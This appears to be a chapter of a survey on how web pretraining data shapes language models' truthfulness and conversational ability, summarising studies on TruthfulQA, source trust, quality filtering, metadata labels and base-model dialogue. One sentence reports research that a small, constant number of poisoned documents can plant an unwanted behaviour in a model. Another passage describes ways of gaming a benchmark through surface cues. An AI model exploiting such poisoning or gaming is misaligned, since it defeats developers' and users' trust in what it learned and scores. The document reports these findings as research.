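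GPT-3 with its most helpful prompt gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with access to the internet. Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The larger models did better on trivia questions with the same wording but no misconception behind them, which suggests that the wording was not the problem. However, Lin and colleagues discarded draft questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so the 58% does not estimate how often it was truthful in ordinary use.

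*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025) reports that scores on the benchmark now seem to rise rather than fall with model size, even for base models. Chat models scored well above base models of similar general ability, which the paper presents as evidence that post-training makes models more truthful. The strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. A larger model may be better at learning myths and also at recognising a question that calls for a careful source, so imitation does not have to make large models less truthful.

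Higher scores on TruthfulQA are weaker evidence than they look, because a program can often pick the true answer without reading the question. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) reported that simple rules could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. TruthfulQA's creators replaced that version with one that offers one true and one false answer per question. They found that nearly all models did better on the new version than on the original, so earlier models had probably not been exploiting the flaw much.

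The new pairs have a similar weakness. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as their length and the number of negative words. It picked the true answer 68.9% of the time without seeing the question, mainly by counting negations. Negation is partly a legitimate cue, since the right reply to a myth is often "no", but a model could learn to deny things without learning which claims are false. Namjoo and colleagues released a subset of 476 pairs, out of 790, on which the same classifier is right only 52.2% of the time.

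Many models may also have seen the questions in training. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) found 47% of TruthfulQA online, and questions found online tended to inflate scores across the twelve benchmarks it examined. *HalluLens* (2025) lists TruthfulQA among the most cited tests of factuality but notes that some of the test's reference answers are wrong or out of date. The 2021 results are still good evidence that web-trained models can repeat popular myths, but a high score today is much weaker evidence that a model has stopped repeating them.

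### Groups of truthful writers

If prediction alone gives truth only a small advantage, models may owe much of their accuracy to clues about who is writing. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea of hidden authors from Andreas's imaginary encyclopedia. It proposes that truthful writers share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model can then group these writers into a single truthful persona and continue a text as a member of that group would, even on a subject it has not seen that writer discuss.

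In one experiment, researchers trained Alpaca, a model that follows instructions, on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions. On the remaining questions, which were about unrelated facts, the proportion of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic grader, and from 32% to 58% according to people. Training on false answers reduced these figures to about 10% and 7%. The same amount of training on ordinary trivia did not make the model more truthful. One explanation is that the training led the model to use a truthful way of answering that it had already learned.

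But the surface cues that Namjoo and colleagues found may explain part of the gain more simply. A model that learns to begin answers with "no" will improve on other questions from the same benchmark. Joshi and colleagues recognised this risk and also tested 83 questions about misconceptions from another source. On these, training on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%. There is therefore stronger evidence that untruthfulness can carry over to a new set of questions than that truthfulness can.

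In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues controlled the writers directly. They invented four arithmetic operations, gave each a true and a false meaning, and trained small transformers from scratch on equations labelled with their writers. Some writers appeared in the training data with only three of the operations, and the researchers tested what the model predicted for those writers on the fourth.

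When the training text included writers who were truthful about all four operations, the model predicted correct answers for a truthful writer on an operation it had not seen that writer use, and false answers for an untruthful one. In another version, every operation had a truthful writer, but no writer was truthful about all four. The model then predicted false answers for a writer who had been right about everything so far, because the most similar writer in its training text was wrong about the fourth operation.

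True statements scattered among unrelated writers were therefore not enough. In the example of the lawyer and the doctor, by contrast, a model could answer well in both fields because each wrote mostly about what they knew. To judge an unfamiliar claim, a model needs writers who are reliable across subjects, and it needs to recognize them from something other than the claim itself. The experiment made writers easy to identify by labelling every equation with its writer, whereas a model trained on web pages must usually infer the writer from the text. Joshi and colleagues also caution that the shared features may be superficial signs of truth rather than a general concept of it.

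### Trust in sources

Style is one such sign. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) took an already pretrained Llama 2 and trained it further on contradictory biographies of 1,000 invented people. For each person, five biographies in one style gave one set of details, and five in another style gave a conflicting set. The model preferred details from newspaper-style text over those from novel-style text in 63.9% of comparisons, and over those from social-media text in 60.7%. It preferred details from correctly spelled text over those from misspelled text in 59.5%. Each side gave only one version of each detail, so disagreement among errors cannot explain these preferences.

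To find out where such preferences come from, the researchers named a fictional newspaper at the start of some biographies. When one group of newspapers agreed with most of the other biographies, the model came to prefer that group's claims about other people, even when the evidence about those people was evenly divided. It could even learn to prefer claims from issues numbered below 1,000 over claims from later ones. Writing style had a similar effect. When newspaper-style and novel-style texts agreed equally often with other biographies, the preference for newspaper style disappeared, and when the novel-style texts agreed nine times as often, it reversed. The model was favoring sources that agreed with the majority, which helps it identify true claims only where most of the text is right.

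*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested whether a source's past accuracy changes how much a model learns from its later statements. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and trained a model on questions and answers about those people. One random tag marked definitions of the aliases that matched the answers, such as one that identified an alias as Cleopatra when the answers described a queen, and another tag marked definitions that did not match.

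In a second stage, the model trained only on new definitions, all correct, each with one of the two tags. Afterwards it answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The tags were meaningless strings, so the difference must have come from the first stage. It was small and became noticeable only in models with at least a billion weights, though a weak version appeared in a small model trained from scratch on an artificial task. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain why, in one test, definitions with a new tag had more effect than those with the reliable tag.

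This resembles an earlier result from Allen-Zhu and Li, whose networks stored more of the useful facts when a special token marked the useful biographies. Their token marked people who would appear again, whereas these tags marked statements that agreed with other text. Both experiments suggest that a network can use a reliable marker to learn which documents to weight more heavily. Neither shows how often this happens on ordinary web pages, where a site's name is a much less reliable marker.

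Trained models also use clues about sources in their prompts. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting information and found that they preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals and social media. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. The experiment tested prompts rather than training data, but repetition had a similar effect in the experiments with false rules.

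### From small corpora to web text

Next-token prediction thus filters out some inconsistency, but not falsehood as such. Krestnikov's nine-point advantage comes from small models and mathematics problems, and nobody knows its size on web text. The best evidence from real prose comes from Wikipedia paragraphs that Krestnikov falsified consistently, replacing every "France" with "Japan", every "Paris" with "Tokyo" and so on. Models trained on an equal mixture of true and altered text assigned a higher probability to the true version of a new paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

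The corresponding test with random replacements is uninformative. A paragraph has too many possible false versions to list, so the pairwise test makes the model look better than it is. Krestnikov tried to calculate the share of probability given to the correct name in paragraphs with a single name, which had nearly 2,800 possible replacements on average. Even a model trained only on the true paragraphs gave the correct name just 5.6%, because it spread the rest over so many alternatives.

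The web also differs from these corpora in ways that could lead a model to favor true statements. Krestnikov deliberately removed differences in style and frequency between true and false statements, but a model trained on the web can use both. Other web pages may also contradict the consequences of a false claim. In one of Krestnikov's additional experiments, some problems included steps that checked the result against another kind of mathematics. With these checks, the smallest models preferred the correct solution to a consistently wrong one in 71% of pairs, compared with 47% without them. This result rests on the pairwise test alone, and the effect was weaker in larger models, so it is only weak evidence that contradictions between web pages make a model less likely to favor false claims.

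However, a false pattern doesn't need to be common for a model to learn it. Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that a small number of planted documents could teach a model a consistent unwanted behaviour, and that this number stayed roughly constant regardless of how much other text the model trained on.

This weak preference for truth matters less for coherent conversation than for accuracy. A popular myth can fit the question, the rest of the reply and the speaker's other beliefs, so a model can learn it without rambling or contradicting itself. GPT-3's answer about the broken mirror was false, but someone who believes the superstition could sensibly have given the same reply.

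## Experiments that filter or label real web text

Experiments with random tokens, invented biographies and planted errors each isolate one fault of web text, but real pages combine these faults in unknown proportions. Researchers study real pages by training the same network on different selections of them and comparing the resulting models, usually on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense.

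### Good pages or useful kinds of page

Wettig and colleagues did this with the corpus they had sorted by topic and format. They trained models with a billion weights on 29 billion tokens each, and varied how they selected those tokens from the 200 billion left after rule-based cleaning and deduplication. The table gives average scores over nine tests.

| Training text | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
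| Random sample of the corpus | 51.6 |
| Formats rebalanced | 53.4 |
| Topics rebalanced | 53.7 |
| Topics and formats rebalanced | 54.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 54.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter, rebalanced | 56.2 |
| DCLM filter | 55.1 |
| DCLM filter, rebalanced | 56.1 |

Rebalancing changes the proportions of topics and formats. When no filter was applied, the team picked pages at random within each kind. To find good proportions, they trained 512 tiny models on mixtures of topics and another 512 on mixtures of formats. They used the results to predict which mixture would lead to the best scores on two of the nine tests, MMLU and HellaSwag. MMLU consists of exam questions from many subjects, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a short passage.

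Rebalancing doesn't favor good science pages over bad ones, yet it raised the average slightly more than the FineWeb-Edu filter did. Part of a "quality" filter's benefit must therefore come from changing the mix of page types in the training text. To measure this part, Wettig and colleagues copied the proportions that each filter produces and again picked pages at random within each type. This kept 84% of FineWeb-Edu's gain but only 35% of the DCLM filter's, so selection among pages of the same type seems to matter more for the DCLM filter. These percentages are rough because the gains are small. If the score behind the 84% had been half a point lower, the figure would have been 65%.

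The most useful kinds of page also depend on the test. The best mixture for MMLU had much more science and academic writing, while the best one for HellaSwag had more tutorials and pages about home and hobbies. The FineWeb-Edu filter raised the MMLU score by four points but lowered the HellaSwag score from 57.5% to 56.0%. Although filtering can raise test scores, both filters made the models worse at predicting held-out text. The loss was 2.69 for FineWeb-Edu and 2.64 for DCLM, compared with 2.49 for the random sample.

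*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) selected pages for specific tests by ranking web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions. Models trained on the top tenth of pages did better on the ten targeted tests than models trained on pages chosen by the DCLM filter, but worse on other tests. A second selection, aimed at 39 different tests, produced models about as good as the DCLM filter's. The two selections agreed on only 32% of their pages, so quite different sets of pages can be equally "high quality".

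### What quality classifiers select

Developers often assume that a quality classifier finds web pages resembling its examples of good text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is only partly true. An ideal classifier, trained on equal numbers of good examples and ordinary web pages, gives a page the score

score = r / (1 + r), where r = p(page | good examples) / p(page | web).

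A page's score depends on how much more common pages like it are among the good examples than on the web. Suppose tutorials make up 20% of the good examples and 10% of the web, while worked exam answers make up 5% of the good examples and 0.1% of the web. The ratio r is then 2 for tutorials and 50 for exam answers. A strict filter therefore keeps the exam answers and discards the tutorials, even though tutorials are four times as common among the good examples.

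The team trained models with 350 million weights on pages selected using several sets of good examples. Stricter filtering generally raised scores on ARC-Easy, a test of school science. But with every set except ARC-Easy's own questions, filtering beyond some point made the models worse at predicting the good examples. With two of the sets, the strictest filters made these predictions worse than no filtering did.

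The team then divided one of these sets into ten bands by the classifier's score. As the filter became stricter, the loss fell on the highest-scoring band and rose sharply on the lowest, which looked most like ordinary web text. The classifier in effect filters its own examples too. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text, and less by imitating a reference collection.

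They support this with a comparison in which web text chosen by a classifier beat the "high-quality" set used to train that classifier, by 53.8% to 50.1%. However, the high-quality set was already the top 20% of web pages according to an earlier classifier, and the winning text was the top 1% according to the new one. The result shows that a second, stricter round of filtering can help, but it is weaker evidence about collections chosen by hand.

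Another experiment tested whether the quality classifier's scores measure how clean text is. The team made text dirtier by shuffling the tokens in some documents. Networks trained on a cleaner mixture often predicted a dirtier one better than networks trained on the dirtier one did, because clean text was easier to learn from. Pages ranked by the classifier didn't show this pattern, which suggests that its scores mostly reflect style and subject.

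### Filtering with more computing power

Each of the WebOrganizer training runs used about 1.7 × 10²⁰ floating-point operations (FLOPs), by the usual estimate of six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. The benefit of strict filtering at that scale may not carry over to much larger runs.

In the benchmark-matching study, the best share of text to keep rose with computation. The researchers compared models trained on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of a pool of web text. Keeping 3% worked best at 10²⁰ FLOPs, 10% at around 10²², and 30% beyond 10²³, although the last figure comes from fitted curves. They summarise the trend as

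percentage to keep ≈ 0.00004 × FLOPs^0.25.

The formula gives a best share of 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which is less than the largest training runs use, but the researchers warn that it may not hold at extreme scales. They also found that the best share rose much more slowly when they trained a model of fixed size on more text. The pool's creators had already cleaned it and used another model to rewrite pages, which produced nearly a third of its text, so keeping all of it is far from using the raw web.

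Mohri and colleagues started from raw Common Crawl text, taking a random sample of 670 million tokens. They compared it with five filtered versions. The loosest kept about half the tokens, and the strictest, the full DCLM procedure, kept 2.1%. Keeping only English text removed 72% of the tokens. They then trained networks of different sizes for as many passes over the text as were useful, and measured their loss on three cleaner collections.

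The smallest network, with 15 million weights, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the raw sample, however long it trained. Networks with 330 million weights or more eventually did best on the raw sample, partly because the filtered versions ran out of new text: 2.1% of the sample is only 14 million tokens. These networks still did better on the raw sample when the researchers enlarged the DCLM version to 100 million tokens, so the shortage of text doesn't fully explain the result.

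The amount of training needed for raw text to overtake filtered text grew quickly with the size of the sample. A network with a billion weights trained on raw text overtook one trained on a version cleaned by rules after about one pass over 670 million raw tokens, about three passes over 2 billion, and about ten over 10 billion. Extrapolating to a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that raw text would overtake filtered text at around 10³⁰ FLOPs, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest existing training run. The extrapolation covers a 24,000-fold increase in text. Small random samples also contain few duplicates, whereas deduplication removed three-quarters of the remaining documents in Olmo 3's pipeline.

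The two studies tested different filtering steps, so their figures for when filtering stops helping don't necessarily conflict. The lower figure is for choosing the best pages from text that is already clean, and the higher one is for removing the crudest junk. It makes sense that basic cleaning would keep helping for longer. In both studies, larger networks made better use of text that smaller ones were better off without.

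More computation would not make every bad page harmless. Mohri and colleagues model a large network as taking a weighted vote among similar training examples. Suppose a share p of those votes goes to the right answer, and a filter keeps a fraction a of the pages with the right answer and b of those with a wrong one. The probability of the right answer after filtering is

p / (p + (1 − p) × b/a).

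If p is 0.9, a filter that keeps wrong pages half as often as right ones raises the probability to 0.947. A filter that keeps both equally often changes nothing, and a filter that selects by style could easily do this with a well-written myth. To see how common wrong pages are, the team matched Common Crawl pages to exam questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini judge them. Pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by at least twelve to one. However, the team chose subjects with rare keywords, and the ratio might be much lower for popular misconceptions.

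### Labelling the source

Developers can also keep a mixed corpus and label each page with its source. These experiments help test the idea that a model infers the source from context. If it already did so perfectly, the label should help little after the first few words.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) describe a method they call MeCo. For the first 90% of training, they put the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each page, but the model did not have to predict the name. They used plain text for the last 10% so that the model would also work without site names.

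A model with 1.6 billion weights, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. Ordinary training took 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo needed a third less data. Replacing the site names with random strings worked equally well, provided each site kept the same string. The benefit therefore came from marking which pages were from the same site and didn't depend on the meaning of the names.

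The researchers could also use the labels to steer the model. On a test of common sense, without worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 54.7% with no web address, 60.9% after the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% after the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The apparent source therefore affected how well the same model answered, as the mixture formula would predict.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and could not reproduce MeCo's improvement, possibly because they used different data and a different test procedure. Of the labels they tried, only full web addresses helped, while broad quality grades and WebOrganizer's topics and formats had no clear benefit. With five worked examples in each prompt, the model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens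 to match ordinary training on 100 billion. Without examples, it scored 46.9%, against 46.7% for ordinary training.

In a follow-up, *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found that these labels were too coarse. The table shows average scores on nine tests with five examples in the prompt.

| Label before each page | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
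| Quality, three grades | 46.6 |
| Quality, two-digit score | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 |
| The same five empty tokens every time | 47.1 |

The differences are small. The team averaged three runs for each method that beat ordinary training, but apparently ran ordinary training only once. If that run happened to score low, it could account for part of every gain.

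The empty tokens were the same before every page, so they carried no information about it. Yet the model's attention weights showed that it had learned to use them differently for documents of low, medium and high quality, so it must have inferred the quality from the text itself. The team also trained small classifiers to read a document's author, topic and quality from the models' internal states. Accuracy on all three was lowest for the ordinary model. These results suggest that a model infers its sources without help, but less fully than it could.

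Labels can also weaken this ability. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained a model on sequences from an artificial grammar with five levels. Each level used one of two sets of rules, giving 32 possible combinations. Half of the training sequences began with labels naming some or all of the rules in use, and the other half had no labels. They then gave the model the start of an unlabelled sequence and checked whether its continuation was grammatical.

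| Tokens in the prompt | Trained without labels (%) | Three levels labelled (%) | All five levels labelled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.0 | 7.2 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 83.4 | 88.4 | 74.0 |
| 25 | 81.6 | 87.8 | 83.0 |
| 50 | 83.4 | 85.6 | 82.4 |

The models trained with three or five labels almost always failed when given only five tokens. Classifiers applied to their internal states identified the rules no better than chance, while the internal states of the model trained without labels already contained a good deal of information about them. With longer prompts, the difference mostly disappeared. The average loss on unlabelled sequences was about the same for all the models, so it did not reveal the problem.

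A likely reason is that a model trained with labels gets less practice at inferring the rules. Training on unlabeled web text provides this practice at the start of every document, where the model must identify the source from a few words. The opening message in a chat is often just as short, so the lack of labels on the web may have helped models to converse. This is still a conjecture, because the grammar is far simpler than real language, and labels had no clear benefit or harm with short prompts in the experiments of Fan and colleagues.

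### Toxic text and junk posts

Some text that developers don't want a model to produce may still be useful in its training. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), by Kenneth Li, Yida Chen and colleagues, argues that pretraining on toxic text improves a network's internal representations, which makes toxic behaviour easier to remove in post-training. This fits the evidence on sources, since a network that can recognise a kind of text has a better chance of avoiding it. Gao and colleagues found a similar effect without post-training when they put Wikipedia's address before generated text. This lowered the text's toxicity, and the reduction was larger in the model trained with labels. However, the argument for keeping toxic text depends on developers correcting the model later, and it applies less easily to false statements, which often have no recognisable style.

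*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* suggests the opposite. The researchers took four finished chat models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, and trained them further on next-token prediction using posts from Twitter/X. Each training set had about 1.2 million tokens. They defined junk in two ways. Under the first definition, junk posts were short and popular, and the comparison posts were long and had no likes, replies or reposts. Under the second, GPT-4o mini judged the content, and its labels agreed with those of three graduate students 76% of the time. Every model then received brief instruction training.

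The table gives results for the Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. "Reasoning" is a set of hard school science questions that the model answers step by step, and "long text" measures how well it finds and combines information in long documents.

| Junk in the posts | Popularity and length: reasoning (%) | Popularity and length: long text (%) | Content: reasoning (%) | Content: long text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
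| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

Before this training, the model had scored 77.2% and 93.9%. The most common new fault in its reasoning was skipping steps. More instruction training and further training on clean text repaired only some of the damage.

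The first definition makes the cause hard to identify because the junk posts differed from the comparison posts in length as well as popularity. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens, and comparison posts had more than 100. A model trained only on very short texts may learn to stop early. The researchers examined the two factors separately and report that popularity predicted the decline better than length, and that each affected different abilities. The average effects come from only four models and one platform.

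With the second definition, replacing a fifth of the junk with better posts prevented nearly all the damage in this model. This helps reconcile the study with that of Mohri and colleagues, whose networks handled a great deal of junk. Those networks trained on junk and useful text together from the start, so they could learn when each was likely. The Twitter experiment trained a finished model on junk alone, so nothing in that training reinforced its other habits. Its results show more about the risk of ending training on junk than about the effect of spam scattered through pretraining.

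### Cheaper learning or possible language

In the WebOrganizer runs, the FineWeb-Edu filter's entire average gain came from four tests that draw heavily on factual knowledge (MMLU, two sets of school science questions and OpenBookQA). Across the other five tests, which include HellaSwag and a set of questions about social situations, the average fell by about half a point. These results don't fit the idea that filtering makes coherent language possible, because in that case the largest gains should appear on tests that require a model to follow a passage.

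The benchmark-matching study found similar results with models of 7 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table compares models trained on text selected by the DCLM filter with models trained on text that had only basic cleaning. In WinoGrande, the model must choose which of two people or things a sentence refers to, and in LAMBADA, it must predict the last word of a passage.

| Test | Basic cleaning only (%) | DCLM filter (%) |
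|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.6 | 63.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.8 | 81.4 |
| LAMBADA | 74.3 | 75.0 |
| WinoGrande | 73.2 | 73.4 |
| HellaSwag | 60.5 | 60.4 |

Filtering therefore seems mainly to reduce the computation needed for learning, especially for learning facts. In the same study, models trained on pages chosen to match the tests needed about a fifth of the computation to reach the average score of models trained on the whole pool. The reduction was more than tenfold for ARC-Easy but less than twofold for WinoGrande. The researchers suggest that specialised knowledge is concentrated in particular documents, while the skills behind WinoGrande can be learned from many kinds of text.

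These tests are only a rough guide to conversation because they consist mostly of single questions with a fixed set of answers. None requires a model to remember what it said three turns earlier or respond to a correction. The 7-billion-weight models in the comparison had also trained on text without the crudest spam. Mohri and colleagues trained on the raw crawl, but they measured only loss and a few multiple-choice scores, so their results don't show how well such a model would hold a conversation.

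## Conversation tests on models that had no chat training

A more direct test of whether pretraining teaches conversation is to give a base model a real conversation without its last turn, then compare what the model writes with what the person wrote. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, by Minwoo Kang and colleagues, applied this test in 2026 to five collections of dialogue. One contains Reddit threads. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat contain people's conversations with chatbots. In MultiWOZ, one person asks another to find and book restaurants and other services, and in DialOp, two people plan a trip.

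The study names seven pairs of models, each a base model and its chat version, and reports results for six. Every model wrote eight versions of the human's turn for each conversation. The chat models received an instruction to continue as the user, while the base models received only the conversation text, so the prompts could explain part of any difference between them.

### Do base models write what people write?

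The first measure is the probability that a model assigns to each token of the turn the person actually wrote. Kang and colleagues report it as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. If a model matched people perfectly, its perplexity on their turns would, on average, equal its perplexity on its own. The table shows perplexities for Reddit.

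| Model | Human turns | The model's own turns |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 |
| Mistral 24B, chat | 13.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 14B, chat | 86.0 | 3.3 |

Post-training made people's comments harder to predict, only slightly for Mistral but more than sixfold for Qwen3. The base models' own turns were about 60% harder for them to predict than human turns, and on WildChat the ratio for Mistral was 2.5, so the study is generous in describing the base models as close to parity. Their word choices seem to vary more than people's, which a lower temperature should partly correct. All five collections are public, so the models may have trained on some of the same conversations, which would make the human turns look easier to predict.

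To compare whole replies, the team used MAUVE, a score between 0 and 1. A separate network converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a program sorts all the replies into clusters of similar ones. Let P be the distribution of human replies over the clusters, Q the distribution of the model's replies, and R = λP + (1 − λ)Q a blend of the two. The program computes two divergences for many values of λ. KL(Q‖R) is large if the model writes kinds of reply that people seldom write, and KL(P‖R) is large if people write kinds that the model leaves out. Each λ gives one point with the coordinates

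exp(−c × KL(Q‖R)) and exp(−c × KL(P‖R)),

where c is a fixed constant. MAUVE is the area under the curve through these points. A model that always gave the safest reply would score badly, because it would leave most of the clusters empty.

| Collection | Mistral 24B, base | Mistral 24B, chat | Qwen3 14B, base | Qwen3 14B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| WildChat | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
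| LMSYS-Chat | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| DialOp | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

On the first three collections, the base models' replies were, as a group, nearly indistinguishable from people's. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, scored lower on the two chatbot collections, at 0.86 and 0.82. All the base models did much worse on booking and planning, where the speaker has a purpose. On MultiWOZ, the chat versions of Qwen2.5 scored slightly higher than their base models.

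MAUVE compares the two sets of replies without using the conversations they came from. Shuffling a model's replies among the conversations would not change the score, so a high score shows that the model writes the kinds of things people write, but not that each reply answers the message before it. The perplexities do depend on the conversation, but showing how much the model used it would require comparing them with perplexities computed without the earlier turns.

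The base models also produced more varied replies. The Vendi score estimates how many of a set of replies differ in meaning. For eight replies to the same Reddit thread, the score was 6.2 to 6.5 for the base models and 3.3 to 5.1 for the chat models.

### A base model's prompt and its continuation

One of the DialOp prompts began with a traveller's goals, which included live music, a budget under $90 and parking for a rented car. Six turns of conversation followed, each labelled "User" or "Assistant". In them, the assistant suggested a place called the Kozy Kar and said it would probably suit a family. The prompt ended with the label "User" and a colon, and the Mistral base model continued, "Is there a place to park?" The real traveller had accepted the suggestion and also asked to visit a memorial. The model's question is different, but it fits the suggestion and the traveller's goals.

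The labels mark the document as a transcript, and the last one determines whose turn the model writes. If the prompt had ended with "Assistant", the same model would presumably have written the assistant's reply. A base model also tends to keep writing after one turn, because transcripts normally continue, so the researchers' program cut off the text at the next speaker's label. Without labels or a cut-off, the same model might look much less able to converse.

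Some continuations were worse. In a WildChat conversation where the user had asked whether the chatbot was ChatGPT 4, the same base model wrote, "How can we make you the me?" Kang and colleagues report that base models occasionally go off topic and can lose track of a speaker's intentions over long conversations. The low scores on MultiWOZ and DialOp are consistent with the second problem, because a good turn in those datasets depends on goals stated at the start.

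Chat models failed in a different way when they played the traveller. After a simple greeting, a person and a base model both replied with thanks, but a chat model immediately listed its requirements for outdoor seating and COVID precautions. Chat models stated an average of 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per turn, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

The team also labelled what each MultiWOZ turn did, such as requesting or giving information. The evidence for base models is weaker here. For single turns, three of the six chat models matched the human mix of actions better than their base models did. For sequences of three turns, most of the differences between base and chat models were small.

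### Letting a chat model choose the reply

Kang and colleagues propose a tandem model as a remedy. A base model writes several candidate turns, and a chat model picks one and uses it unchanged. In one version, the chat model first plans what the speaker believes and wants. In the other, it checks the candidates in order against a list of criteria and takes the first that passes.

When Qwen3 chose among Mistral's candidates, the MAUVE score on MultiWOZ rose from 0.67 to 0.87, and the sequences of actions were closer to people's than those of any single model. On Reddit the score fell from 0.97 to 0.93, and the replies became somewhat less varied. The method is less reliable than the study's summary suggests. When the same chat model chose among candidates from Qwen3's own base model, the MultiWOZ score fell from 0.71 to 0.40.

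Choosing among a chat model's candidates did not help, and scored only 0.10 on MultiWOZ. The human-like wording therefore came from the base model. Where the chat model helped, it did so by picking which of several plausible turns suited the conversation.

### How little it takes to obtain an assistant

Those tests had the models write the human's side of the conversation. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) examined the assistant's side by comparing a base model with its chat version. The researchers had the chat version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 questions, always choosing its most likely token, and checked how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The others were mostly stylistic words, such as "However" or "Thank", and phrases used in refusals.

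These figures overstate how similar the two models are, because the base model predicted each word from the chat model's answer up to that point. If the base model differs at about one position in five, its own answer will usually diverge from the chat model's within the first few words, and the differences were largest near the start. Without a suitable prompt, base models often repeated the question, invented more questions or gave background instead of answering.

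Lin's team then wrote a prompt called URIAL that describes a helpful assistant and gives three sample questions with carefully styled answers. On the team's own test, base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B with this prompt matched or outperformed the chat versions that their developers had trained.

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that part of this success came from how the program picked tokens. They tested models on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10. On the first turn, a Mistral base model given no examples scored 6.61 when it always took the likeliest token, with a penalty for repetition. URIAL raised the score only to 7.00, and the chat version scored 8.06. The base model's score depended heavily on temperature, while the chat version did about equally well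 at every setting. This fits the theory of scattered errors, if post-training lowers the probability of bad choices that a base model avoids only at a low temperature.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the examples in the prompt. The table shows first-turn scores for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with six examples.

| Examples in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.25 |
| Questions with their answers | 7.81 |
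| Answers without questions | 6.98 |
| Questions without answers | 5.10 |
| Answers moved to the wrong questions | 2.13 |

The last row contains the same text as the second in a different order, yet it led to far worse results than giving no examples. A predictor that infers what kind of document it is reading should behave this way, because if every answer so far belongs to another question, the next one probably will too.

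Chat training also needs few examples. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made LIMA by training a 65-billion-weight base model on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens. Three-quarters of these came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, so the web already contained much of the assistant's style. People rated LIMA's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Of 50 answers the team examined, 44 met the requirements of the prompt. LIMA could also hold a coherent conversation of several turns even though its training examples included no dialogues, and adding 30 dialogues greatly improved this ability.

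### Training on answers alone

A model might still learn from LIMA's thousand question-answer pairs that answers should fit questions. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* by training models on the answers alone. They also trained models on single narrow tasks. The table shows how often an automatic judge preferred each model to one trained on the full pairs, where 50% would mean equal quality.

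| Further training | Llama 2 7B (%) | OLMo 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Answers without questions | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| School mathematics | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

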